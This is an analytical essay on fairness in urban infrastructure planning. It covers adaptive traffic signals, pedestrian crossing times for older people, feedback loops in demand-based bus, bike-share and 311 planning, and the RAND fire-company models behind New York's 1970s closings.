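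The study's routes use speed limits and ignore congestion, so they do not show what would happen if many drivers switched to them at once. The researchers also checked the routes Google Maps and MapQuest gave at the time and found no sign that either avoided particular neighborhoods. That check is now nine years old, so it is weak evidence about current apps.

### Side streets and the main road

Two of the most widely used adaptive traffic signal systems, SCOOT and SCATS, measure how fully vehicles use each green light and give more green time to the direction that uses it most fully. Where a busy road meets a quiet one, this gets more cars through the intersection, but a few drivers on the quiet road can wait a long time.

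*FairSCOSCA* adds two possible corrections. One reduces the extra green for the busiest direction by a penalty that rises exponentially with the combined waiting time of vehicles on the other approaches. The other applies when a car reaches a red light early in the other direction's green, ending that green a few seconds sooner and giving the time back in the next cycle. The makers of SCOOT and SCATS keep the details of their software secret, so the study uses its own approximation of the two as a baseline. It also tests a fixed cycle and Max-Pressure, which favors the direction with the longest queues. The table gives the results in seconds, averaged over 20 simulated runs.

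| Controller | Average delay, all vehicles | Median delay, trips starting on main road | Median delay, trips starting on side roads | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | 325 | 318 | 338 | 2,677 |
| Max-Pressure | 145 | 133 | 164 | 1,247 |
| Standard adaptive | 127 | 115 | 138 | 878 |
| Adaptive with waiting-time penalty | 114 | 98 | 129 | 852 |
| Adaptive with early switching | 129 | 115 | 140 | 808 |

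Side-road drivers waited longer than main-road drivers under every controller. The waiting-time penalty let 2.8% more vehicles through, so in this test the fairness measure did not reduce efficiency. It also cut the median delay by 17 seconds for main-road drivers but only 9 seconds for side-road drivers, which widened the gap between them from 22 seconds to 31.

The researchers nonetheless conclude that the penalty reduces discrimination against side roads, based on a separate set of averages in which the gap in delay between side roads and the main road shrinks from 6 seconds to 2. But in those averages delay rises for both groups, from 135 to 143 seconds on the main road and from 141 to 144 on the side roads, which is hard to reconcile with an overall average that falls from 127 to 114. For now, the overall drop in delay is better supported than the claim about side roads.

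These measures count vehicles, so they treat a full bus the same as a car with one person in it and leave out pedestrians.

### Time to cross the road

Pedestrians usually cross the main road while the side street has a green light, because main-road traffic is stopped then. A program that shortens a quiet side street's green light by a few seconds therefore also gives people less time to cross the wider main road.

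Programs that minimize car delay also tend to lengthen the signal cycle when traffic is heavy, because each change of direction loses around 5 seconds to the amber light and a pause when every light is red. With two changes per cycle, this lost time is 17% of a 60-second cycle but only 8% of a 120-second one. If the crossing is green for 15 seconds in both cycles, a pedestrian who arrives at a random moment waits 17 seconds on average in the short cycle and 46 seconds in the long one.

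Older people also need more time to cross the street. Crossings in the UK assume a walking speed of 1.2 meters per second. Asher, in *Crossing the road in time*, measured 3,145 people over 65 in the general population and found that only 16% of the men and 7% of the women reached that speed. Most were too slow for the crossings or could not safely complete an eight-foot walk. Webb, Bell and colleagues (2017), in another paper titled *Crossing the road in time*, analyzed 31,015 measurements of people aged 60 and over in England, taken between 2002 and 2014. Only 10% were fast enough, and women and less wealthy people fared worse.

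People with limited mobility are slower still. *Why didn't the senior citizen cross the road?* (Western, Withall and colleagues, 2025) used data from two UK trials that had recruited people over 65 with poor leg strength, balance or gait. The 1,110 participants analyzed walked at 0.77 meters per second on average, and only 17 reached the 1.2 meters per second that the standard assumes. At the average speed, they would need 6.5 seconds to cross a road 5 meters wide, but the standard allows 4.2.

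Western and colleagues found no significant link between walking speed and how deprived a person's area was. This does not contradict Webb and colleagues, because everyone in Western's sample already had limited mobility, and poverty may affect who loses mobility. Participants who were not white walked more slowly, at 0.66 meters per second, but there were only 56 of them.

The tests probably overstate the problem somewhat. Participants walked only 4 meters indoors from a standing start, and people seem to walk faster outdoors. Some UK crossings also have sensors that hold the traffic until the road is clear, although the green signal may end before then. On the other hand, nobody in the tests was carrying groceries or tired from a long walk.

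Data on pedestrians in general can hide those who walk too slowly to cross in time. US signal designs commonly assume a walking speed of 3.5 feet (1.07 meters) per second. *Vehicle and Pedestrian Traffic Signal Performance Measures Using LiDAR-Derived Trajectory Data* tracked people at an intersection with laser sensors and found that most walked faster than that. This is compatible with the UK results, because most people at a crossing are not old, and those who cannot cross in time may have stopped going there.

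Western and colleagues suggest timing the green signal for a walking speed of 0.7 meters per second. Boston's rule of 20 seconds for a 45-foot crosswalk already comes close. On a crosswalk of that length, going from 1.2 to 0.7 meters per second makes drivers on the main road stop for about 8 more seconds in every cycle. A program that minimizes car delay would never make this change unless a constraint required it.

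### Counting people instead of cars

Another remedy is to change the optimizer's objective. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 papers on using machine learning to control signals at several intersections and found that only two had objectives that included anyone outside vehicles. They then trained a controller to minimize the number of people delayed at each moment, giving equal weight to car occupants, bus passengers and pedestrians. They tested it in a simulation of three intersections on Elgin Street in Melbourne, with 20 runs per scenario.

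The table compares it with a green wave (a fixed plan that times the lights so cars can pass through several in a row) and with whichever other tested controller kept pedestrians waiting least.

| Scenario | Green wave: car delay / pedestrian wait | Traveler-based: car delay / pedestrian wait | Best for pedestrians: car delay / pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak | 140 s / 316 s | 98 s / 77 s | 156 s / 46 s |
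| Rush hour | 258 s / 309 s | 134 s / 72 s | 238 s / 57 s |
| Near capacity | 306 s / 604 s | 192 s / 63 s | 218 s / 42 s |

The traveler-based controller produced less total delay per person than any other, 17 to 33% less than the green wave in these three scenarios. The waits under the green wave look too long to be realistic, since ten minutes is many signal cycles and the laser study found that pedestrians waited an average of 11 seconds at its intersection. The comparison with the other learning controllers is therefore more useful.

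The controller still favored cars over pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues explain that far more people were in vehicles than on foot, so the controller reduces its total most by keeping cars moving. Weighting each person equally helps a crowd outside a station but does little for three older people at a bus stop across from a line of commuters.

Near capacity, a different learning controller cut the average pedestrian wait by a third, from 63 seconds to 42, while total delay across all travelers rose by only 2.8%. In this simulation, at least, a small increase in total delay could have greatly shortened the wait for people on foot. The objective counted only total delay, so optimizing it did not favor this trade-off.

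The controller also has a minimum green time of 10 seconds, in which a person walking at 0.77 meters per second covers 7.7 meters, or about two and a half traffic lanes. Zhang and colleagues report no extremely short greens in their off-peak test, so this may rarely matter. But the objective does not include walking speed, and nothing in it would stop the controller from using the minimum on a wide road.

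Like the Esslingen test, the Melbourne simulation leaves out the income and age of the people nearby. In the Bay Area, having many households without a car is one of the factors that make a tract disadvantaged. It is reasonable to expect extra waiting at crossings to affect the most people in such places, but none of these studies tested this.

The simulator has data on every pedestrian, but a city using such a controller on a real street would need sensors to count people live. Zhang and colleagues suggest Bluetooth scanners as one option. These scanners detect devices, so they would miss older people who go out without a phone, and the controller would change the lights as if those people were not waiting.

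## Does planning from past demand starve places that already lack service?

Cities set bus frequencies, repair schedules and bike-station sites months or years ahead, usually from records of past use. Those records depend on the service people already have. They show no bus trips where no bus runs, and residents who waited a year for one repair may not report the next pothole. A forecast from such records predicts low demand where service is poor, and an optimizer that follows the forecast allots less service there. The next year's records then show even less use. This feedback loop is separate from the coverage gaps in phone data because it can happen even when a city records every trip.

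### Three rounds of planning

Suppose a city runs 100 buses a day, 60 in Westside and 40 in Eastside. The two areas have the same population, and their residents would travel equally often with equal service. Each year the planner counts the trips in each area and divides the next year's buses in the same proportions. Eastside's future share of the buses depends on how strongly the number of trips responds to service.

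| How trips respond to buses | Eastside's buses at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more buses bring 84% more trips | 40 | 35 | 29 | 20 |
| 50% more buses bring 50% more trips | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50% more buses bring 22% more trips | 40 | 45 | 47 | 49 |
| 50% more buses bring 50% more trips, but the records miss a fifth of Eastside's | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 |

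If trips rise faster than buses, Westside's 60 buses carry 84% more trips than Eastside's 40. Eastside then has 35% of all trips, so it gets 35 of the 100 buses the next year. Fewer people find that service worth waiting for, and Eastside's share of trips falls to 29% and then 20%. After three rounds it has half the buses it started with, though its residents need to travel as much as before. An optimizer that maximized total trips would immediately send all 100 buses to one area.

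Planning from past demand does not always widen the gap. If trips rise more slowly than buses, Eastside's few buses are fuller than Westside's, and planning slowly corrects the imbalance. That seems likely where buses are already frequent and another one only shortens the wait. Trips are more likely to rise faster than buses, which widens the gap, where service is so thin that people cannot rely on it. If trips rise in proportion to buses, the gap persists, unless the records also miss some of Eastside's riders.

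Transport researchers have suspected such a loop for some time. *Distributive impacts of demand-based modelling* starts from the hypothesis that repeated rounds of forecasting and investment widen the gap between people who travel a lot and people who travel little.

The clearest measurement of a feedback loop comes from restaurants. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of four US metropolitan areas, using real daily schedules from phone data. A program suggested where to eat, and the researchers retrained it weekly for about three years on the visits it had helped to cause, then compared it with the same program trained only once. With retraining, at least a fifth of venues lost all their visits from simulated residents under each of the four algorithms tested.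 Retraining caused more than half of this loss, which fell mostly on less active, lower-income neighborhoods. The effect may differ in size for infrastructure, because a city does not replan its buses every week and a list of suggested restaurants leaves out most venues by design.

### Forecasts that are worse for poorer areas

A bad forecast can also start the loop. Zheng, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Equality of opportunity in travel behavior prediction with deep neural networks*, found that models commonly predict travel behavior less accurately for some social groups than for others, and that the gaps remained when they changed the models' design. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction*, criticize earlier forecasting research for ignoring systematic underestimates of demand in disadvantaged neighborhoods.

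*Deep learning-based travel choice prediction with provable and adaptable fairness guarantees* (Chen, Xu and Peeta, 2025), a study led from Drexel University, offers a way to limit gaps in accuracy between groups. The method starts with a model that estimates how likely each person is to choose a way of traveling, such as transit, and counts someone as a transit rider if that probability passes a cutoff. It then adjusts the cutoffs for each group until the difference in accuracy is within a limit chosen by the agency, and a statistical test checks the result. According to Drexel University's *Ethical AI Aims to Make Transportation Planning Work for Every Community*, tests on national travel survey data showed much smaller gaps between groups and strong overall performance.

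A model can be equally accurate in two areas and still undercount bus riders in one of them, which matters because planners allot service by total ridership. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each area take the bus, and the model mislabels 20 of every 100, making it 80% accurate in both. If all 20 errors in one area are bus riders labeled as drivers, the model forecasts 20 riders there instead of 40. If the errors in the other area are 10 riders labeled as drivers and 10 drivers labeled as riders, they cancel out and the forecast is 40.

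An agency could prevent this by also equalizing recall (the share of actual riders the model finds) and precision (the share of predicted riders who actually ride) across groups. Every group would then have the same proportional error, because forecast riders divided by actual riders equals recall divided by precision. Chen and colleagues reduced the gaps in both measures in their tests.

Bike-share planners face a harder problem because a new station has no past demand to plan from. Zhao and Luo (2026) report in *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* that the richest fifth of Manhattan neighborhoods has 22.8 stations per 10,000 residents, while the poorest fifth has 6.3. They trained a model on established Citi Bike stations in New York and used it to forecast demand at new ones. They break down the forecast error for 16 of the new stations by neighborhood income, in standardized units of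 demand.

| New stations | Number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| High income ($90,000 to $149,000) | 6 | 0.343 |
| Near the median ($60,000 to $85,000) | 3 | 0.588 |
| Low income ($36,000 to $59,000) | 2 | 0.717 |
| No census income figure | 5 | 1.586 |

The error rises as income falls and is largest where income data are missing. But only two stations are low-income, and the five with no income figure may not be in poor areas, though Zhao and Luo group them with the low-income stations. Without those five, the below-median stations have an average error of 0.64, still nearly twice that of the high-income stations. The figures also don't distinguish forecasts that are too high from those that are too low, so they cannot show that the model underestimated demand in poorer areas.

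In the New York data, 52% of the 312 new stations were in low-income areas. When Zhao and Luo ranked the stations by forecast demand alone, as a planner might, only 20% of the top 10 and 28% of the top 30 were in those areas. In the 16-station sample, however, the same kind of ranking chose low-income stations almost in proportion to their number, so the effect depends heavily on which stations are being ranked.

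### Problems that nobody reports

Cities also plan from complaints. New Yorkers report fallen branches, rats and broken heating through 311, the city's line for non-emergency problems. A neighborhood with few complaints may have few problems, or its residents may report fewer of them.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, use duplicate reports to separate how often problems occur from how often people report them. After the first report establishes that a problem exists, the number of further reports before an inspection is used to estimate how often people in that place report such a problem. If a fallen branch draws four more reports over the next eight days, people report it about once every two days, so it probably lay there for about two days before the first report. The method assumes that reports arrive independently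 and at a steady rate, so it suits problems on a public street better than bedbugs in an apartment.

The researchers applied it to 223,416 requests about street trees between 2017 and 2020. A hazardous tree in poor condition went unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For illegal damage to a tree, the delays were 15.9 and 30.7 days, and for roots damaging a sidewalk or sewer, they were 111 and 221 days.

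Differences by income and race were much smaller than this twofold gap. An increase of one standard deviation in income per person was associated with a reporting rate about 5% higher. The same increase in the white share of residents was associated with a rate about 6% higher, and in the Black share with a rate about 4% lower. The poverty rate had no clear link to reporting, and places with more Hispanic residents reported slightly faster. Income and race therefore explain only part of the difference in reporting between neighborhoods.

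The evidence on age is less settled. Liu and colleagues found slightly slower reporting in neighborhoods with an older median age, while a later New York study of five kinds of problem, including street damage and rodents, found that neighborhoods with older residents reported more. The results may differ because people of different ages notice different problems, but neither study tested this.

Slow reporting is only one source of delay. For the most dangerous tree problems, the typical repair came within 2 days of the problem occurring in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported such problems quickly but the city fixed them slowly, so a campaign to encourage more complaints would do little to speed up repairs there.

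Sorting complaints can add another disparity. *Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026) examined how New York's Department of Buildings decides which complaints to escalate, group together or defer. Complaints from the poorest fifth of areas led to fewer correct escalations than those from the richest fifth, even when the complaints were equally severe. Areas with fewer escalations produce fewer records of confirmed defects, so a program trained on those records could rate those areas as safe.

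The researchers trained programs to do the sorting and rewarded one for treating income groups equally. That program came close to equal treatment but handled 4 to 7% fewer complaints. The programs are prototypes, and the department's existing rule did better than they did on elevator complaints.

### When low demand means low need

Low recorded demand sometimes reflects low need. A street with new pavement draws few pothole complaints, and a neighborhood of 80-year-olds may have little use for a bike station. Spending more in such places would take service from people who need it.

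Complaints can be checked against inspections. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, matched 9.6 million New York complaints from 2021 to 2023 with 1.04 million city inspections. They kept only inspections that did not respond to complaints. Rodent inspection records do not give the reason for a visit, so they kept those where inspectors had checked many buildings in the same tract in the same week. Predictions from a model that used only complaints had a correlation of just 0.10 with the conditions inspectors later found. Adding past inspections raised it to 0.53.

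Most of that improvement came from the inspections, since a street in bad condition one year is often in bad condition the next. Complaints added little for four of the five types of problem with inspection data. Rodent complaints were useful, especially when inspections were scarce. Places in worse condition did report more, but among places in the same condition, richer, better-educated and whiter neighborhoods reported more.

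Simple adjustments for under-reporting can fail. Liu and colleagues compared reporting rates with the number of reported problems per tree, a common measure of need. Neighborhoods that reported faster had slightly fewer reported problems per tree, so a planner could not use that figure to find the places that under-report.

Aldridge and colleagues propose using duplicates to estimate the true number of problems, but their formula corrects in the wrong direction. It divides complaints by one minus the share that are duplicates. Suppose two neighborhoods each file 100 complaints, with 50 duplicates in the first and 10 in the second. The formula estimates 200 problems in the first and 111 in the second. But the first has reported only 50 separate problems, many of them repeatedly, which suggests that residents miss few. The second has reported 90 and probably has more that nobody mentioned.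 Aldridge and colleagues list applying the correction as their most urgent next step, so the error probably did not affect their results. A city that used the formula, however, would favor the neighborhoods that complain most about each problem.

Unmet demand for trips is harder to check, because no one can count the journeys people would make if they had a bus. Zhao and Luo train their model to reduce the gap in forecast demand per resident between richer and poorer areas. This assumes everyone would cycle equally with equal access, which may be wrong where residents are older or the streets are steep. They also add a fixed bonus to the score of each low-income station. The bonus raised the low-income share of the top 10 from 20% to 60%, but in the 16-station sample it filled all 10 places with low-income stations, so the size of the bonus is a policy choice.

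The evidence that this sacrifices no demand is doubtful. The low-income stations chosen for high forecast demand had a lower average forecast than those chosen at random, which should not happen if both averages came from the same forecast.

The best test of unmet demand is to provide the service and count who uses it. Even then, low ridership could be due to the price or the lack of safe bike lanes.

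### Inspections, promises and access

New York already rates every street about once a year and inspects for rats block by block, without waiting for complaints. But Balachandar and colleagues found usable inspections for only 5 of the 139 types of problem in their data. The parks department has considered sending inspectors to areas that report slowly, and ordering problems by when they probably began instead of when someone reported them. Aldridge and colleagues suggest escalating a random sample of low-priority complaints, which would show how many serious problems the usual sorting misses.

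Minimum service levels are another remedy. New York publishes target times for responding to 311 requests, such as 14 days for a hazardous tree, but the parks department misses many of them. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, used 75,076 inspection requests from 2019 to simulate other ways of dividing the same number of inspections among the five boroughs. They measured the total burden of delay, counting each uninspected request as a 100-day wait, and the gap in that burden between the best-served and worst-served boroughs. A balanced policy reduced the total burden by 19% and the gap by 55% compared with the city's actual practice. On requests from 2022, which the researchers had not used to design the policy, the reductions were 34% and 51%.

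This is strong evidence that the city could improve both at once, but the measured delay begins only when somebody reports a problem. The balanced policy raises Manhattan's share of inspections from 7.2% to 9.1%, although its residents already report fastest, and cuts the Bronx's share from 11.6% to 9.2%. The Bronx would not necessarily wait longer, because the policy also changes which requests inspectors handle first. Liu and Garg note that a city could add estimated reporting delays to their method, which would count more of the waiting in Queens and Brooklyn, the two slowest boroughs to report.

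For buses and trains, planners can replace ridership with access, meaning the number of jobs, clinics or shops that a resident could reach in a fixed time. Access depends on the map and the timetable, so a poor service gets a low figure even if nobody rides it. Martens (2006), in *Basing Transport Planning on Principles of Social Justice*, made a similar case for planning based on need. Golub and Martens (2014), in *Using principles of justice to assess the modal equity of regional transportation*, applied an access measure to plans for the San Francisco Bay Area. Almost every neighborhood had much worse access by transit than by car. Both proposed investment programs were forecast to reduce the rate of "access poverty" compared with building nothing. Because nearly every neighborhood fell short, Golub and Martens also mapped the low-income communities in areas with poor access as candidates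 for further investment.

An access measure still depends on whose trips the planner considers. A count of reachable jobs is a poor measure of access for retired people, who may need a pharmacy more. Walking speed also matters. At 1.2 meters per second, a bus stop 400 meters away is under six minutes from home, but at the 0.77 meters per second that older people with limited mobility averaged in the UK trials, it is almost nine. A planner who assumes the faster speed will overstate which places many older residents can reach in time.

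## Did response-time models help the Bronx burn in the 1970s?

New York's poorest neighborhoods had by far the most fires in the late 1960s, so planning fire protection from past demand would have favored them. Annual alarms nearly doubled from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, and the fire department at first opened extra companies (crews with either an engine, which pumps water, or a ladder truck) in the Bronx, Harlem and central Brooklyn. In 1972 the city began closing companies with the help of mathematical models, including some in those neighborhoods. Large parts of the South Bronx burned or emptied during the 1970s.

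The models came from the New York City-Rand Institute, which Mayor John Lindsay's administration set up with the RAND Corporation, a research organization that had worked mainly for the military. The institute's fire project ran from 1968 to 1975. Most people who have written about the project have a stake in the argument. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) is a modeler's history, since Kolesar was on the project team. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, the models' main critics, campaigned against the fire company closings. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, in *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, defends John O'Hagan, the fire chief and later commissioner who carried out the cuts. She is a member of his family, but her rebuttal cites many documents that others can check.

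### Predicting travel time

The team wanted to know how much longer fire engines would take to arrive if the city closed a company. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, found that the average distance to a fire falls with the square root of the number of companies:

average distance = K × √(area ÷ (companies − busy companies))

K is a constant that depends mostly on the street layout. The average number of busy companies is the alarm rate multiplied by the total time companies spend on each alarm. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) therefore needs only a region's area, its number of companies, its alarm rate and this time per alarm.

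A second formula converts distance into time. *Improving Fire Department Productivity* (Swersey, Goldring and Geyer, 1993) gives a version based on tests in four smaller cities, in which trips longer than 0.38 miles take 0.65 minutes plus 1.7 minutes per mile. If K is 0.6, the average trip in a region of 10 square miles with five free companies is 0.85 miles and takes 126 seconds.

Each additional fire company shortens trips by less than the one before. In that region, the third company saves 25 seconds a trip, but the eighth saves only about 5. Losing a company therefore always looks least harmful in a district that has many, unless the analyst also counts the district's fires.

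The models used travel time as a proxy for deaths and damage, which they did not predict. Swersey, who had worked on the RAND project, and his colleagues write that studies of what a minute of response time is worth had produced no valid general results. In a 1975 article quoted by Thomson (2012), the RAND team presumed that faster arrival would save lives and property but acknowledged that "the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

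### One parameter between two goals

Walker (1974), a member of the project, explains the main choice in *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems* with an imaginary city that has ten fire companies and two regions of equal size, one with many fires and one with few. Placing eight companies in the first region and two in the second gives the lowest total response time, while placing five in each gives equal coverage. Walker thought there was no single correct answer. He argued that people in the quiet region also pay taxes and should not get very slow service because they are careful with fire.

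Kenneth Rider, another member, expressed this choice as a single parameter, p, in *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies*. The model equalizes average travel times across regions when p is 0 and minimizes the citywide average when p is 1. Values in between are compromises, and values above 1 move toward equal workloads for the companies.

One objective that behaves this way is a weighted sum of the regions' travel times, where each region's weight is its area × (alarms per square mile)^p. At p = 0 the weight is the region's area, and at p = 1 it is the number of alarms. The table applies this objective to Walker's city, assuming 10 square miles per region, 800 alarms a year in the busy region, 100 in the quiet one, and fire companies that are always available.

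| p | Companies, busy / quiet region | Travel time, busy region | Travel time, quiet region | Average per alarm | Alarms per company, busy / quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 5 | 126 s | 126 s | 126 s | 160 / 20 |
| 0.5 | 7 / 3 | 112 s | 151 s | 116 s | 114 / 33 |
| 1 | 8 / 2 | 107 s | 176 s | 115 s | 100 / 50 |
| 1.5 | 9 / 1 | 104 s | 233 s | 118 s | 89 / 100 |

In the truck example, minimizing a total put the burden on the vulnerable neighborhood. Here it helps the vulnerable neighborhood, which has the most fires and so contributes most to the total. Equalizing travel times takes three companies away from the busy region, slows its trips by nearly 20 seconds, and gives each company left there 60% more alarms, even though it sounds fairer.

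Rider found that one value of p closely reproduced New York's existing allocation. Officials could therefore use the model to describe the city's past compromise as easily as to recommend a new one, and those who set p decided who gained. The model also worked only at the level of regions, and in its 1974 executive summary, RAND told cities not to use it to judge particular firehouse sites.

### How a busy district came to have companies to spare

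According to Thomson, the RAND team looked for possible closures in areas where response times were fast enough that the city could close a company and fire engines would still arrive at least as fast as in other areas with a similar level of hazard.

Suppose two districts of 10 square miles are in the same hazard class. The first has ten companies and an average travel time of 100 seconds, and the second has five and an average of 126 seconds. Closing a company in the first would add about 3 seconds, so its service would still be much faster. The rule would permit closures there until only five companies were left. This is reasonable if the two districts have equally many fires. But if the first district has more fires than others in its class, which may be why the city gave it ten companies, the comparison counts companies it needs as surplus.

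Many fire companies in poor neighborhoods were recent additions. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, report that the firefighters' unions won 16 new companies there in 1968 through arbitration over workloads. Most were "second sections", extra crews that shared a firehouse with an overworked company. Closing one of two engine companies in the same firehouse does not change the distance from the nearest firehouse to any fire, so it slows the response only when the other engine is already out.

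According to a 1974 RAND report that Wolfe quotes, about half the fire companies in the Bronx were typically unavailable at 8 o'clock on a summer evening. In Walker's city, closing one of the busy region's eight companies adds 63 minutes of travel over a year's alarms, while closing one of the quiet region's two adds 94, so an analyst would close one in the busy region. But if four of the eight are already out when each alarm comes in, closing one there adds 200 minutes, and it is better to close one in the quiet region.

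The square-root model subtracts busy companies, but using a daily average understates how many are busy during the evening peak. RAND's later firehouse-siting model assumes that every company is always free. Swersey and colleagues found this assumption reasonable in New Haven, Connecticut, where the busiest company was out 4.5% of the time. It was a poor one for the Bronx, yet Green and Kolesar write that the siting model played a central role in New York's later closings.

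The siting model cannot explain the Bronx closings of 1972 and 1974, however, because RAND did not develop it until 1975. In a 1974 lawsuit, a fire chief testified that the department had weighted distances by whether companies were available. Wolfe lists no Bronx companies among the seven that the city closed in November 1975.

### What the city closed

The city made its first round of cuts in November 1972, disbanding six of its 375 fire companies and moving seven others. It also began sending fewer companies to alarms that were probably minor, a policy called adaptive response. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, an account of the joint project, reports savings of over $5 million a year and describes the result as "a more equitable distribution" of companies. The city made further cuts as it ran out of money.

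Wolfe counted companies opened and disbanded from 1965 to 1977:

| Borough | Opened | Disbanded | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| Brooklyn | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Manhattan | 2 | 9 | −7 |
| Queens | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Staten Island | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The openings add up to 21, although Wolfe gives a citywide total of 23. Her figures are evidence against the idea that the department stripped the Bronx to protect Manhattan. But they start in 1965, so they include the companies added during the build-up. The Bronx could have had more companies in 1977 than in 1965 and still have lost some while its fires were increasing.

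Joe Flood's 2010 book *The Fires* focuses on 12 backup companies, called second sections, that the city withdrew, seven of them in the Bronx. Wolfe replies that the city disbanded only seven of the 12, including three in the Bronx in 1974. It used the other five to form new companies in the same boroughs, all but one of them within three-quarters of a mile.

Other counts are higher or lower, probably because they treat moves and temporary closures differently. According to Thomson, the Wallaces count 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. Green and Kolesar say that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies.

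The models had no part in one of the largest cuts, which was to staffing. The number of uniformed firefighters fell from 14,325 in 1970 to about 11,500 in 1975, and the city reduced the standard crew on each engine and ladder truck by one. In 1974 the department gave poor neighborhoods some protection by keeping six-person crews on 32 companies there, while companies elsewhere had five.

### The Wallaces' charge

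The Wallaces obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973. They argue that the cuts RAND recommended set off an epidemic of building fires and worsened an epidemic of abandonment. They treat fire as contagious because the area with frequent fires spread while fires also became more frequent inside it. If a weaker fire service lets more buildings burn, tenants and landlords leave, and the empty buildings endanger their neighbors.

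Thomson summarizes the Wallaces' four technical criticisms. The models used calculated travel time instead of data on deaths, injuries, damage and workloads, and RAND had checked its formulas only against its own simulation. After the cuts, nearly every measured indicator of firefighting got much worse, and this decline appeared to have triggered the spreading fires. The Wallaces also found that the city had generally removed fire companies from areas with many fires.

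The first criticism is the strongest, and the modelers largely conceded it when they said the value of a minute of response time was unknown. The second goes too far, because Kolesar and Blum used field measurements as well as simulation, and the team timed real trips with stopwatches. But Wolfe acknowledges that the timing study recruited companies with moderate workloads, to avoid burdening the busiest, and counted only trips that began at a firehouse. The data therefore left out trips by companies sent straight from one fire to the next, which were common on a bad night in the Bronx.

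The other two criticisms depend on timing, which partly weakens the Wallaces' case. By their own account, contagious fires took hold in 1968 and abandonment was growing by 1969, when the city was still adding fire companies. The closings did not start the fires, but they could have made them spread faster or last longer.

The Wallaces also see a deliberate policy behind the closings. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, used RAND's alarm data in his 1970 memo recommending "benign neglect" on race. In 1976 Roger Starr, the city's housing commissioner, proposed "planned shrinkage", which meant hastening population loss in declining neighborhoods so that the city could concentrate service cuts there. These documents show a political climate in which neglect was acceptable, but not how the fire department chose which companies to close. Starr's proposal also came after most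 of the closings, though the Wallaces trace his ideas to a 1966 book.

### The modelers and Wolfe reply

The dispute reached *Management Science* in 1980, after Jan Chaiken of the RAND team published a paper on transferring the models to other cities. Wallace and Wallace (1980), in *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models*, questioned the team's professional responsibility and competence. Chaiken and three colleagues replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations and that Chaiken's paper barely mentioned New York. That is a fair objection to raising the allegations in response to his paper, but it doesn't justify the closings.

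Wolfe cites a more substantial point from the same exchange, which is that the Wallaces' work had projected 340 civilian fire deaths for 1976, but 289 people died. She also mentions an error in the city's count of deaths that year and does not say whether 289 is the corrected number. She adds that deaths per structural fire fell from 0.0061 in 1958 to 1971 to 0.0054 in 1972 to 1978. This suggests that the average fire did not become deadlier, but it does not rebut the charge that the cuts led to more fires, because deaths per fire can fall while both fires and deaths increase.

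The defenders' argument about the second sections is stronger. When the city gave Engine 82 in the Bronx a second crew, Engine 85, in 1967, Engine 82 remained the busiest company in the city. RAND traced this to the dispatch rules, which called for three engines and two ladder trucks at every alarm if they were available. The new crew spent much of its time as an unneeded second or third engine at trash fires and false alarms. Sending fewer companies to minor alarms could therefore free crews without new hiring, and might make up for some closings.

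Flood puts more weight on politics. Halbur (2010), in *Pencil Pushers the Culprit in New York Fires*, summarizes Flood's book as showing that RAND's money-saving cuts led to deadly fires in the poorest neighborhoods. According to Wolfe, Flood also claims that O'Hagan altered model results to spare powerful districts. Wolfe responds that rerunning a simulation with different inputs is the normal way to use one, and cites a Queens company that closed on schedule despite an assemblyman's objection. One example cannot settle the matter, and Green and Kolesar write that "overtly political" considerations affected the closings. If Flood is right about the altered results, the blame shifts from the formula to the people who overrode it.

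### How much the models can explain

According to the fire department's annual figures, which Wolfe reproduces, structural fires in the Bronx rose 28% between 1969 and 1976, compared with 17% in the rest of the city, even though the borough was losing residents.

| Structural fires in the Bronx | 1969 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied buildings | 9,052 | 9,608 | 9,383 | 8,647 |
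| Vacant or mostly derelict buildings | 1,885 | 4,130 | 4,613 | 3,473 |
| Total | 10,937 | 13,738 | 13,996 | 12,120 |

Vacant buildings account for about nine-tenths of the increase to 1976. The true share is probably lower, because the 1975 and 1976 figures include partly vacant buildings in poor condition, some of which the department may have counted as occupied in 1969. The high share is consistent with abandonment as the main cause, but it does not rule out the closings as a cause, since the Wallaces argue that poorly fought fires were one reason buildings became vacant.

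The budget crisis made some closings almost certain. Green and Kolesar write that the mayor's office explicitly asked for closings, and that the department used the models to find the ones likely to do the least harm to fire protection. So the models had more influence on which companies closed than on how many. RAND said that recent changes in the number and location of companies were "based partially" on its analysis.

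The models also made the closings easier to defend. Unions and neighborhoods sued, and Green and Kolesar credit the analysis with helping to defeat the suits. Wolfe shows that in the two main federal cases, from 1972 and 1974, the judges decided only that the closings could continue while the cases went on. Both cases ended by agreement, without a ruling on whether the city had targeted neighborhoods by race.

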